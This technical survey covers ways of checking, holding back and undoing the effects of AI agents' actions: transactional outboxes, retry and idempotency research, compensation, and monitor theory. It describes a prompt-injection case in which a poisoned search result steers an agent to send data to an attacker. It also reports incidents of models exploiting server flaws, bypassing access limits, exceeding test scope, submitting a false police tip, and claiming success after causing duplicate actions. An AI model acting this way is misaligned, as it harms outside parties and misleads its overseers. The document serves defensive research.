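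Information can also affect an action without appearing in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a poisoned search result that tells an agent to submit its findings to an attacker's website. The agent sends its own research, so comparing the text it sends with the search result would not reveal the connection. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, replaces the search result with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still make the call. In another example, an agent saves a confidential forecast in its memory and puts it in a report three days later. Cordon starts a new transaction for each task, so it could catch this only if the saved forecast kept its label.

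On Cai and colleagues' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real connections, and 92.1% of those it reported were real. It analyses logs after a run, which is normally too late to stop a message. But it adds only about a quarter of a second per unit of execution it examines, so a system that already holds messages in an outbox might have time to use it.

### The 45 risky workflows

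Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each of which led to a harmful effect if nothing intervened. They created the workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk:

- writing to a sensitive file
- writing to a sensitive file through a command
- sending out a secret from earlier in the session
- using a command to send out something derived from a secret
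- deleting a large number of files

For comparison, they used adapters that imitate existing types of defence, such as prompt guards, sandbox policies and output filters.

| System | Stopped before commit | Detected only after commit | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers who built Cordon also designed the workflows and the adapters, and the risks they chose correspond closely to Cordon's invariants. The perfect score therefore shows that Cordon enforces its own rules across varied tasks, but gives little evidence of how it would handle attacks that its designers didn't anticipate. Each of the nine types of defence was tested only on its own five workflows, so the adapters' score of 14 is a total for separate defences. A company that used several of them together might have stopped more.

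Some of the workflows did not need a check of the whole task. In one, an agent investigating a checkout problem ran a routine-looking helper command that added data to a configuration file for SSH, a remote login system. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy's blast-radius limit allowed. Cordon caught both by checking what each command did to the shadow copy, and Caper could probably have caught them too. The evidence for checking whole tasks comes mainly from the two types of risk that involve secrets, which account for 18 of the 45 workflows.

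### Approvals, time and harmless tasks

The researchers also ran the 45 workflows with three ways of answering Cordon's requests for approval. The times include waiting for the answer.

| Response to requests | Mean time | Model calls | Approval events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 | 0 |
| Approve all | 31.35 s | 119 | 45 |
| Reject all | 23.64 s | 125 | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | 127 | 40 |

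Rejecting risky actions made the workflows 7.5% faster on average because Cordon stopped them early. The number of model calls also fell in all three modes, mainly because Cordon cut off long unsafe runs. These reductions would not carry over to harmless tasks, which Cordon has no reason to stop. Cordon's own processing took 22–23% of the running time, not counting approval waits.

There was about one approval event per workflow, which seems manageable. But every workflow was risky, so this rate does not show how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary work. If it interrupted people often, they might stop reading the requests.

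A system that blocked everything would also have stopped all 45 workflows, so the results on harmless tasks matter. On part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded in 90.0% of cases with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it succeeded every time with and without Cordon. Cordon evidently interferes with little ordinary work. A harder test would use harmless versions of the risky workflows, such as summarizing logs that contain a key without revealing anything secret in the summary. Caper's tests included harmless versions of this kind.

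The researchers tested rollback by replaying five failed runs in 15 trials. Cordon undid the damage in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no differences in the files, and let the task resume in every trial. Two standard commands in Git, a version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences and failed every time, largely because they don't remove files that Git isn't tracking. Adding a command that deletes those files raised the success rate to 12 out of 15, and the remaining three failures came from changed file permissions. However, the full sequence of failing, undoing and resuming took 179 milliseconds with Cordon, longer than the 100–111 with Git, because Cordon does more of its work before anything goes wrong.

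### When the agent needs a reply

Holding back actions that nobody can undo is an old idea. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, called these "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, and required systems to defer them until commit. Gray also saw that this fails for a travel agent, who has to negotiate with airlines, hotels and car rental companies and needs their answers to complete a trip. Each booking is a finished transaction for the company that accepts it, so the travel agent cannot defer every booking until the whole trip is settled.

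An AI agent has the same problem. Suppose the agent in the outage example needs to ask an engineer which of two servers to restart. While Cordon holds the question in the outbox, the engineer can't answer it, so the agent can't continue. Cordon could treat the question as a separate task and send it at once, but it would then have to check the question without any record of the steps that follow.

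Sometimes the reply comes from a machine. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that run applications together. The agent has to apply a change to the real cluster and see what happens before it can choose the next step. A shadow copy of some files would not help, and a live cluster is hard to copy.

Atomix (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays only the effects it must. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the flight, hotel and car reservations immediately, so the agent gets real confirmations. It holds the confirmation email and gives the agent a placeholder reply that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. The drawback is that outsiders can see the reservations before the task commits, and cancelling them may cost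 money.

This depends on someone correctly labelling each action as reversible or not. In a test with 500 emails that should never have gone out, Atomix sent none when the labels were right and 300 when the researchers deliberately mislabelled email. Cordon also relies on descriptions of what each tool reads, writes and sends. It rejects tools that lack such a description, or records them as violations, but a wrong description could still let an effect through.

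Cordon holds network traffic, with one exception. If a tool is described as needing the network, a command can reach approved hosts through a proxy that records the traffic. This lets the agent download a file or look something up, but the request leaves before the final check and may contain private information. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) identifies a similar privacy problem in agents that save time by making calls early when they expect to need them. Even if the agent later abandons the plan, the service has already received the request.

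### Harmless tasks that combine badly

Checking a whole task still misses harm that arises between tasks. Lyu and colleagues recorded an example with two agents on a Kubernetes cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every application running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one application, using whatever version that application was running.

Agent A listed the applications before the trial copy existed. Agent B then read the faulty version and created the copy from it. Finally, agent A repaired the three faulty applications on its list. Both agents followed their instructions and reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and was due to receive live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version.

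A check of either task alone would find nothing wrong. CoAgent instead notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read, and the agent decides which of its own steps to redo. On ten sets of tasks designed to conflict, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and its correctness was within 5% of the sequential runs. Agents with no coordination succeeded in 13% of trials. CoAgent relies on the agents' judgment, and in one test with an inexpensive model, they misjudged 5% of the notifications.

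### After an effect has left the outbox

Cordon cannot undo the Slack message after sending it. It keeps a record of the message's destination, origins, authorisation and delivery status so people can investigate and decide whether to send a correction or replace the key. Each outgoing action also has a unique identifier to prevent Cordon from sending it twice after a crash. If Cordon cannot determine whether a message went out, it resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

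A crash during a task is easier to handle if none of the task's effects have been released yet. Cordon cancels a task that had not started to run and repeats a check that was in progress. After a crash just before commit, Cordon completes the file changes if they still match its saved list and otherwise rolls them back. If a command was only partly finished, a person has to review it.

Even without a crash, a task with several outgoing actions can end up half done, for example if the Slack message goes out and an email to customers then fails. Cordon can save all the local files as a unit, but it has to send messages to different services separately. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no system of this kind can prevent partial commits unless the outside services support a joint commit, which ordinary email servers and most web services do not. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then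 stops and reports which actions succeeded and which failed.

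## When the outcome is uncertain: rereading, retrying and undoing

Atomix can report which actions succeeded only if the outside services confirm them. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to send a supplier $100, and the connection times out before a reply arrives. The service may never have received the request, may have made the payment, or may still be processing it. The supplier may be paid twice if the agent repeats the request, or not at all if it doesn't.

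### True, false or unknown

The natural response is to look at the account before trying again. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a wrapper, a layer of software between an agent and its tools, that does this after any ambiguous reply. It tests a postcondition with a check that only reads data, so repeating the check cannot cause a second payment. The check has three possible answers:

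| Answer | Meaning for the payment | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|---|
| True | The supplier has received $100 for this invoice | Reports success |
| False | The payment did not happen | Sends the request again |
| Unknown | The evidence does not settle it | Waits and checks again, up to a set number of times, then reports failure |

The third answer is needed because a completed payment may not be visible immediately, just as Terraform sometimes fails to find newly created AWS objects. With only two answers, a check made too early would return "false" and the wrapper would pay again. Whoever writes the check therefore has to know how slow the service can be. If its payment list can lag by a minute, a payment missing after two seconds should count as unknown.

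Some services let a system read a balance but not look up a particular request. For these, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, suggest reading and locking the balance before sending a payment, then checking it afterwards. If the system tried to pay $100 from a balance of $500, then $400 means the payment happened, $500 means the system can send it again, and any other figure leaves the system unable to tell. Without the lock, even $400 would prove little, since someone else might have made a $100 payment. The researchers call the procedure "a mess" and note that most platforms assume the service can recognise a repeated request.

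Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper in a simulator with one of Google's smaller models, Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts, delayed updates, partial writes and conflicts at three rates. Each figure below comes from 25 runs:

| Task | Fault rate | Runs with duplicates, retrying without a check | Runs with duplicates, with the wrapper |
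|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

The differences are all in the same direction, but with so few runs, those for the customer task at the low and medium fault rates are not quite statistically significant. The study did not count missing actions separately. At the high fault rate, the wrapper raised the share of customer tasks that succeeded from 64% to 100%. This measure evidently tolerated some duplicates, since 20% of those successful runs contained one.

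A separate test of the customer task suggests that much of the benefit came from retrying less. Agents succeeded in about 58% of runs when they retried without checking, about 72% when they checked before retrying, and about 80% when they checked but never retried. In all three groups, the success rate and the duplicate rate add up to 100%, so the failures were probably all duplicates. The simulated timeouts occurred after the service had received the request, so agents that gave up rarely left work undone. On a network that often loses requests, agents that never retry would leave work undone more often.

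### Requests that take effect late

Even an accurate, up-to-date reading cannot show that a request will never take effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this limits every method based on rereading alone. Suppose a method always completes the payment within 10 minutes if the original request was lost. It must send a second request within that time. If the original request instead takes an hour to go through, every reading in the first 10 minutes is the same as if it had been lost, so the method still sends the second request, and the supplier later receives both payments.

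The proof doesn't apply if the service guarantees a maximum delay, because the agent can then wait that long and check once, but few services guarantee one. Li simulated delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours and had software wait an hour before checking. The required actions happened exactly once in only 84% of runs, which took 50 simulated minutes on average.

In the simpler case in Li's main experiment, the request had gone through and only the reply was lost. Six frontier models caused duplicates in just 0.5% of these runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they caused duplicates in 56% of runs. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate, mostly because they had allowed for the delay in reading data but not for the delay in the request itself.

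An idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to the first request and repeats on any retry, solves this problem. The service acts on each key at most once, so it makes one payment even if both requests arrive. When Li gave every simulated service support for keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a late request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

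Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out the result of each choice when a check finds no sign of the original request. For the payment, the number of times the supplier gets paid is:

| Response | Request was lost | Request is still in progress | Payment happened but is not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
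| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

RetryBench counts a retry as justified if the service guarantees that repeating a request with the same key cannot have a second effect, or if there is reliable evidence that the original request has ended without any effect and cannot have one later. Without such evidence, a retry with a new key may still turn out well if the original request was lost, but it counts as unjustified because the agent was only lucky.

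It seems unwise to let a model manage the keys. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and an invalid one. Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes.

Software can instead calculate a key from the content of the request, as Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues do, but then two genuine payments of the same amount may get the same key. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) estimated how much this matters from recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed partway through. In 30 of 143 cases, the agent did harm while recovering, and in all 30 the damage remained at the end of the run. Twenty of these recoveries repeated an earlier effect, four deleted something unrelated to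 the task, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Blocking repeated content could have stopped all the harmful writes in 14 to 18 of the 30. It would also have blocked necessary writes in 30 cases, such as when an agent had emptied a shopping cart and needed to add the same product again.

### UndoBench: recovering from a lost reply

Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that arose naturally, whereas *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults deliberately to control when each one occurred. The benchmark has 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases and messaging, and the main experiment used 12 of the workflows. Each trial had two runs with the same starting conditions, one normal and one with a fault. The recovery rate counts only trials in which the normal run succeeded, so it doesn't penalise an agent for tasks it fails even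 without a fault.

In the main experiment, the service made the change but its reply was lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but their recovery rate was only 46.7%. The more capable Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in just 21% to 22% of trials when they retried without checking. Idempotency keys raised this to only 33%, mainly because just three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised them. When the researchers added support for keys to all 12, recovery rose to 97% with no duplicates.

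The best response also depends on when the fault occurs. On four workflows with several steps, Gemini and GLM had these recovery rates:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check before retrying | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If nothing has changed yet, a simple retry works as well as any other approach. A change that stops halfway is much harder to handle, and checking first helped in only one of the four workflows. There, the agent found that a new version of a cloud service was already running, so it could redirect traffic to it. In another workflow, a leftover lock file prevented Git from working. The agent had no permitted way to repair the damage, so knowing about it would not have been enough.

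### When to abstain

Sah and colleagues also examined what happens in all 12 workflows when the reply is lost and the software checks before retrying. In five of them, the software could observe whether the change had happened, for example by looking for a release tag or a copied file. It found the change and did not repeat it. In the other seven, which included a card payment and an alert to an on-call engineer, it had no way to check, so it did not retry.

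The recovery rate was 100% in both groups, excluding one observable workflow that the agents never completed even without a fault. This result is less impressive for the seven unobservable operations, because the service had always made the change before the fault struck, so doing nothing was always correct. If the fault had struck before the change, doing nothing would have left the task undone every time.

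Abstaining is therefore a choice about which error to risk. It is usually right for a payment without a key, because someone can still make a missed payment tomorrow but may struggle to recover a duplicate. It is usually wrong for an urgent alert, because a second alert is a nuisance, while a missing one could leave an outage unattended. UndoBench counts both kinds of duplicate as failures, but someone writing limits for a real system could allow repeated alerts and forbid repeated payments.

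An agent that abstains also needs someone to take over. Agents in Li's experiments could ask a simulated operator, who knew whether each request had taken effect and replied after 15 minutes. In runs where a fault left the outcome unclear, the frontier models asked the operator 87% of the time and caused duplicates 13% of the time if they had no way to reread an action's result. If they could reread it, they usually relied on what they saw and caused duplicates in 28% to 31% of runs. They therefore caused more duplicates with an incomplete view than with no view, at least when a well-informed operator was available. A real operator might have to phone the payment company to learn whether a request had taken effect.

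### Why a refund does not restore the earlier state

Suppose a later check shows that the supplier did receive $200. Nobody can roll back a payment made by an outside service, so the company has to ask for a refund. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, trace this idea, called compensation, to work by Davies in 1973.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applied the idea to long-running database transactions that delay shorter ones by holding on to data. A saga divides such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones that commit separately. The system guarantees that it will either complete them all or run compensating transactions for those already completed.

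Colombo and Pace illustrate this with a bookshop. The shop takes a book out of stock, packs it while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop refunds the customer and unpacks the book, then returns it to stock. Compensation usually runs in reverse order because, for example, the shop should not list the book as available if nobody manages to unpack it.

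A refunded payment stays in the account's history, unlike a change that was rolled back, and the bank may have charged a fee. For this reason, Li still counts a double charge as a duplicate after it is refunded. The customer may also have missed another payment while the money was gone, and the refund does not change that.

Other people may also have changed the same data in the meantime. Suppose an order reduces the stock from 10 books to 9, and a second order for two books reduces it to 7. If the first order fails, resetting the stock to 10 would erase the second order. The right compensation is to add one, which gives 8. Stonebraker and colleagues mention a harder case, in which an employee gets a 10% raise by mistake and then a genuine raise of $5. A weekly wage of $1,000 would go to $1,100 and then $1,105. Dividing by 1.1 to reverse the mistaken raise would give $1,004.55 instead of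 the correct $1,005.

In *A trace semantics for long-running transactions* (2005), Butler, Hoare and Ferreira require compensation to restore only "an acceptable approximation" of the earlier state. In their example, a bookshop that has charged for an out-of-print book returns the money and sends an apology. The programmer has to decide what is acceptable for each action, so each compensation needs its own postcondition.

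Compensation can also go wrong. Refunding a payment that never happened would be a new error, so the system must first determine which actions took effect. The reply to the refund request may also get lost, leaving it unclear whether the refund went through, just as with the original payment. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* therefore recommends making each compensating step safe to repeat.

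### What users report about recovery

Almost none of the tools that people use offer compensation for actions in outside services. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public evidence of eight recovery mechanisms in 50 systems. Twelve were research systems, and the other 38 were coding agents and other software for running agents. None of the 38 offered such compensation. They relied on asking for approval, isolating the agent and restoring local files.

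Hapuarachchi fixed the search and grading rules before collecting any data. Two AI models searched and graded the evidence separately, other AI agents helped to resolve their disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label against its source. A report counted as real use only if an identifiable person described using the mechanism in an actual run. This produced 128 reports, all about the 38 systems in practical use:

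| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 19 | 15% |
| Partial recovery | 54 | 42% |
| Failure | 45 | 35% |
| Unclear | 10 | 8% |

Resuming from a saved point led to full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes did so in 1 of 15. Logs worked best, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let people find out what had happened and repair it themselves.

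Some of the undo commands did new damage or undid only part of a change. A user of the coding agent Aider ran `/undo` to remove a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, "revert" removed the main agent's edits but left those made by its sub-agents. A user of the code editor Cursor reported in *Critical Data Loss Bug*, a February 2026 forum post, that undo had deleted files instead of restoring them. A member of staff replied that Cursor was already tracking the problem.

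An undo is a change, so it can have an effect envelope too. A frame condition that allowed the undo to alter only the agent's edits would have protected the Aider user's work. Kilo Code would have needed a postcondition requiring every edit from the task to be gone, and a check that could detect the sub-agents' edits.

The reports are better evidence of how recovery fails than of how often it fails, so the 15% figure can't be treated as a success rate. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was on GitHub's issue pages, where people mostly write when something has gone wrong. The study also recorded at most one outcome for each mechanism in each system, so a feature that had worked thousands of times could appear once, as a failure.

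### When a failed check still prevents harm

Before commit, a failed check can stop the entire change, as in EffectMatch, but after commit it can only stop the steps that follow. If a check finds that a customer's payment failed, the bookshop can still hold the parcel, but once the courier has collected it, the shop can only ask for it back.

The order of the steps therefore determines how much a check can prevent. Stonebraker and colleagues, like Gray, recommend leaving until the end any step that nobody can undo. For the supplier's invoice, the agent would confirm the amount, the delivery and the bank details before paying. It would then find a wrong account number while it could still stop the payment, rather than after the money had gone to a stranger.

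Such a report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and the agent may not provide one. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they caused a duplicate. Even when people learn of the damage at once, repairing it depends on what has survived, such as the copy of the DataTalks.Club database that AWS still had.

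## Effects that these checks cannot see

EffectMatch, Cordon and Ethereum's proposed assertions all judge a change by what it did, so they don't have to predict what a program will do, which is impossible in general. But a checker can judge only the effects that appear in a record it can read, and some harmful effects are never recorded there.

### Why checking is easier than predicting

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A similar argument rules out a perfect predictor of effects. Suppose a tool always correctly predicts whether a program will delete the customer table. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tool on the program's own code, deletes the table if the prediction is no, and stops without deleting anything if the prediction is yes. The prediction is wrong either way, so the tool cannot exist.

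Prediction still works for many ordinary programs. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) mentions proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. For some policies, a compiler can write the proof. But nobody can write such a proof for an agent's next command, which depends on a language model's reply.

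Checking the program's effects is much simpler once it has run. A database transaction changes a finite number of rows, and a checker can compare each one with the permitted set. This works even for the program that defeats the predictor, because by then it has either deleted the table or not, and the checker can roll back the deletion. If the program never stops, a time limit ends it.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

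Schneider's main result concerns monitors that watch a program step by step and can stop it before any step. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. The monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done with different data. Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose every violation shows at a definite point in a single run. The argument has three steps:

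1. The monitor sees one run, so the policy must judge each run on its own.
2. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't count on later steps to put things right. If a partial run is unacceptable, every continuation of it must be unacceptable too.
3. The monitor has to act after a finite number of steps, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable at some particular step.

Schneider's example of an enforceable policy forbids a program from sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program when it next tries to send a message.

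Other policies are harder to enforce, as these examples adapted from the paper show:

| Policy | Safety property? | Can the monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No message after reading a file | Yes | Yes, by stopping the program before it sends |
| Every customer who pays eventually gets the service | No | No. However long the wait, the service could still come later |
| Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource | Yes | No. Stopping the program doesn't stop the clock |
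| Nobody waits more than 60 program steps for a resource | Yes | Yes, by stopping the program before the next step |

A transaction can sometimes do more than this kind of monitor, because it can undo steps as well as prevent them. If the payment and the service both take place in one database, the system can let the customer pay first, then refuse to commit unless the service is there too. This turns the requirement that the service must come eventually into a rule against committing a payment without it, which the system can check at a definite point. A buyer on Stacks gets the same protection by requiring the seller's account to send an NFT in the same transaction. This doesn't work for a service that takes place outside the transaction, such as a haircut the following week.

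### Why one run cannot reveal a leak

Secrecy fails at step 1 of Schneider's argument because it depends on more than one run. Take two programs that read a secret bit and then print a bit. One always prints 0, and the other prints the secret:

| Secret bit | Program that always prints 0 | Program that prints the secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one program prints a secret value and another always prints 0. When the secret is 0, both programs print 0 and leave the system in the same state, so a check of that state cannot accept one and reject the other, although only the first leaks the secret. An output of 1 wouldn't prove a leak either, because a program that always prints 1 would produce the same output. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs with different secrets.

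Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, build a general theory of such policies. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is itself a set of runs. One version of secrecy requires that, for any two runs t and t′ of a system,

public(start of t) = public(start of t′) ⇒ public(t) = public(t′),

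where "public" means the part that an outsider can observe. The program that prints the secret breaks this rule, because its two runs look the same to an outsider at the start and different at the end. The version that Clarkson and Schneider discuss does not count a difference in whether the program finishes. A program that ran forever when the secret was 1 would satisfy it, although an outsider could learn the bit by waiting.

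Hyperproperties also cover averages. A system can meet a one-second target for mean response time over all its runs even if one run takes five seconds, so checking that run alone can't show whether the system meets the target.

Restricting what a system may do can also break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs don't depend on it. A restricted version that always outputs the secret leaks it, even though every run of that version was already possible in the original. A cap on deletions doesn't have this problem, because removing some of a system's possible runs cannot create one that deletes too much.

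The result of a check can itself leak information. Suppose an agent may add customers to a database but may not read the customer list, and an invariant requires every email address to be unique. The agent tries to add Maria's address, and the database rejects it. The rollback leaves the table unchanged, but the rejection reveals to the agent that Maria is already a customer.

A tester can look for leaks by running a program twice from the same snapshot with different secrets and comparing the runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduces two formal languages for stating such comparisons, because the standard ones can refer to only one run at a time. Software can then check a mathematical model of a system against the statement. AI agents rarely have such a model, and two runs of an agent often differ for reasons unrelated to the secret.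 Comparing two values of a 128-bit key also gives little information about the other 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The lineage tracking in Cordon and the substitution test in NeuroTaint can therefore give evidence of a leak, but they can't prove there was none.

The alternative is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check in one run, such as Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file, but this ban also blocks harmless messages.

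### Disclosures that change nothing

An agent can disclose data without changing any of it. Suppose an agent may query the table of 10,000 customers but may not alter it. It reads all the addresses and sends them in requests to an outside website. The table is unchanged, so the state delta is empty and the frame condition passes. The invariant also passes, and so does the postcondition if the agent finishes its task.

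The resource limit is the only part of the acceptance rule that could help, if it caps the amount of data read. An agent that needs one customer's address could be limited to reading one row. This would prevent the mass disclosure, but the agent could still send that address to the wrong place.

### Effects on other people's systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes things that Claude, the company's AI model, did during tests and internal use that nobody had intended. Anthropic groups them into four categories:

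- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says it notified each agency, and that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. It left out the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which makes it hard for outsiders to check its assessment of the impact.

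A check limited to the agent's own files could pass in all four categories. When an agent submits a form, the new record is on someone else's server, and the agent's side may keep only a confirmation page. The website's owner can see the record but doesn't know what the agent's task allowed. The company running the agent does know, but it can't see the record, so the two would have to cooperate to check it.

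In another set of tests, which had more serious effects, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. A check on whether the model had found the data would have missed these effects, and so would a full comparison of the simulated network before and after each run.

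Telling a model that its actions are real may not be enough to stop it. In a September 2026 assessment of other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to include stronger signs that the events were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

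*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent with no connection cannot submit a form to a real website, so nobody has to observe what the form does there. Developers often choose weaker safeguards. Weng and colleagues studied the places where 40 agent systems call a language model. Of the requirements that called for removing an ability from the model altogether, the code did so for only 25%. It relied on a check for another 40%, and on an instruction in the prompt for 8%. Removing access is the most reliable of these options, but an agent whose job is to fill in web forms cannot work without it.

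### Effects that arrive later

A change can look harmless when the check runs and cause damage later. Suppose an agent asked to reduce a company's storage costs adds a rule that deletes every file 90 days after its last edit. The state delta at commit is one new line in a settings file. If the system applies such rules overnight, it will have deleted years of old invoices by the next morning.

The checker can catch this if the limits also cover the creation of the rule. A frame condition could forbid new deletion rules, scheduled jobs and permissions unless the task calls for them. The system could also give the overnight deletion its own envelope, such as a cap on the number of files, so that the deletion is checked when it runs. Ethereum's proposed assertions have the same weakness with spending permissions, which someone can use in a later transaction.

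Neither remedy works when the later effect happens elsewhere. If an agent publishes a faulty software package in a public repository, the only immediate change is a new entry there. The harm occurs on the computers of people who install the package next month, which are outside the agent's observation boundary.

### Effects on beliefs and decisions

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form and falsely said that it might have information about one of the cases.

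Even with full access to the police database, a checker would have found only one new tip, which is what the form is meant to produce. The tip is harmful because it is untrue and someone might act on it. A detective could spend a day on it, or a family could hear that there was a new lead. None of this appears in the state delta, and deleting the tip afterwards would not return the detective's time or undo the family's disappointment.

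The Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam, so it may have misled nobody. But the police objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the tip. If a detective had believed the tip, the correction could have come too late.

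A limit can still prevent some of these effects by restricting the action that leads to them. The rule "submit no forms" would have stopped the false tip without anyone having to judge whether it was true. When the agent's job is to send information, such a rule isn't an option, so someone has to check the content.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose an agent that manages an online shop may lower a product's price by at most 2% per change. After 35 cuts of 2%, the price is 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49 times the original, so the agent has cut it by more than half without breaking the rule. Each check passes because it compares the new price only with the previous one.

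Comparing each price with a fixed starting point, such as the price on 1 January, would prevent this. For spending, the system needs a running total. Enforcing a limit on that total is consistent with Schneider's theory, because the monitor can treat all the payments as one long run and detect the violation at the first payment that takes the total over the limit. In practice, it is hard to keep one accurate total when several agents are spending at once and some requests have uncertain outcomes.

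*Bounded Execution Programs for Consequential Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a way to do this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft, dated August 2026, is one person's experimental proposal, and the task force has not adopted it. The only implementation it describes comes from Schrock's team.

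Under the proposal, someone signs a plan that lists the permitted actions, the order in which they may happen and a set of budgets. Each action has a fixed charge. Before approving an action, the system requires for every budget the action draws on that

reserved + consumed + amount ≤ limit.

"Reserved" covers actions that the system has approved but not started, and "consumed" covers those it has started. Suppose the budget for refunds is $500 and each refund has a charge of $100. Three refunds have gone out and one is waiting:

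| Request | Reserved | Consumed | New charge | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth refund | $100 | $300 | $100 | $500 | Approved |
| Sixth refund | $200 | $300 | $100 | $600 | Rejected |

The check and the reservation happen in one uninterrupted step, so two agents cannot both claim the last $100. AWS's server-removal tool needs the same precaution so that two removals cannot together reduce capacity below the minimum.

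If an agent cancels an action before it starts, the amount reserved for it goes back into the budget. Once the request may have reached an outside service, that amount counts as used even if the connection times out, so an agent can't gain extra attempts from an uncertain result. A separate limit caps how many attempts a plan may ever reserve, including cancelled ones. This keeps the records from growing without end, but a faulty agent could use up the whole allowance by repeatedly reserving and cancelling.

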